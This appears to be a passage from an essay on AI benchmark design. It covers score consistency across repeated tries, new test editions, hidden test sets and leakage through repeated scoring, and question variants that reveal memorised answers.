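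At 97% accuracy, a model would get about 65 of the exam's 2,176 answers wrong. If it failed 14.2% of the families, those errors would fall in about 19 families, with three or four wrong answers out of 16 in each. A leading model therefore typically fails on this exam by missing a question that it usually gets right. A person who sees one wrong answer might assume that the model lacks the skill.

Weaker models were much less consistent. The gap between succeeding at least once in four tries and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 points for the least reliable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. More reasoning time may therefore fix many of the remaining text failures, but fixing the visual ones will probably require models with better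 vision.

A fair comparison with the 85.8% would give people the same 16 prompts instead of assuming they would score 100%. Someone who answered each prompt correctly 98% of the time would get all 16 right in only 72% of the families, if the mistakes were independent. People also get bored when they count coffee mugs repeatedly, and may make more mistakes as a result.

### New rounds of writing

When a test becomes too easy, its builders can ask people to write harder questions, as Google is doing with its public contest. The new questions restore the difficulty, but they come from new writers with different skills, who search for questions that newer models get wrong. The table gives an invented example of two editions of a test.

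| Answerer | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 35% |
| New model | 90% | 60% |
| People | 95% | 95% |

If the builders test only the latest model on the latest edition, they report 60% both times and a steady gap of 35 points. Models seem to have made no progress, although the new model beats the old one by 25 to 30 points on either edition. The second edition is harder for models but no harder for people, perhaps because its writers were more skilled, searched for longer, or practised on a stronger model.

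The ARC contest results can mislead when read as a single series. The winners scored 55.5% in 2024, 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, but the drop in 2025 came with the change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. In the same month, o3's scores on the two tests differed by 50 points.

To connect two editions, builders should test old and new models on both and have the same group of people answer both. They should also hire some writers for both editions, and have all of them write ordinary questions for comparison. Companies often withdraw old models, so builders need to keep copies of open-weight ones or collect plenty of answers from a model while it is still available.

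### Hidden questions

Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training on them directly. Google, for example, published only about a fifth of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam. But testing a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to its developer's computers, so secrecy depends partly on trusting the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents a trial of cryptographically secure environments for testing proprietary models. In principle, such a system can run the test without showing the questions to the developer or the model to the testers.

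Encryption does not stop developers from training on similar questions. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that models can do unusually well on a secret set if it resembles the public one too closely and they have trained on enough similar material. *ARC-AGI-3* addresses this by making the secret games substantially different from the public ones.

Scores can also leak information about a secret test set. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes that contestants had their programs scored on ARC's hidden puzzles about 10,000 times over four years. If 10,000 programs each had an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 puzzles, the luckiest would score about 69%, and its makers might think they had found a better method. Real entries are less independent, so luck would raise the top score less, but teams can still learn from their scores which changes to keep. Limiting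 the number of attempts helps, as does saving a final set that nobody can use until the contest ends.

Secrecy also makes errors in the questions harder to find. Outside reviewers such as FutureHouse found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. Builders who keep all their questions secret need to pay independent experts to check the answers under a confidentiality agreement.

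### Variants of the same question

Variants of a question can show whether a model has learned a skill or just an answer. A model that has memorised "four mugs" will fail when the picture contains six. Variants also reduce selection bias, provided that the test's builders don't choose them by whether models fail them. The seed question was included because a model got it wrong, but its variants are included only because they resemble it.

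Suppose people find the seed questions and their variants equally easy, but a model gets 70% of the seeds right on fresh attempts and 95% of the variants. The seeds probably exploited accidental details of the wording or picture. If the model instead gets about 70% of both right, its weakness is broader. If it later gets 100% of the published seeds right but still only 70% of secret variants, it was probably trained on the published questions.

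Small changes can also make a question harder for people, who may find 14 overlapping mugs harder to count than four, so people need to answer the variants too. All four prompts in a family depend on one writer's idea, so 544 prompts contain only 136 ideas. A developer who trains a model on thousands of artificial pictures of mugs could raise its score on every version of the mug question, including the secret ones, without making it any better at reading receipts.
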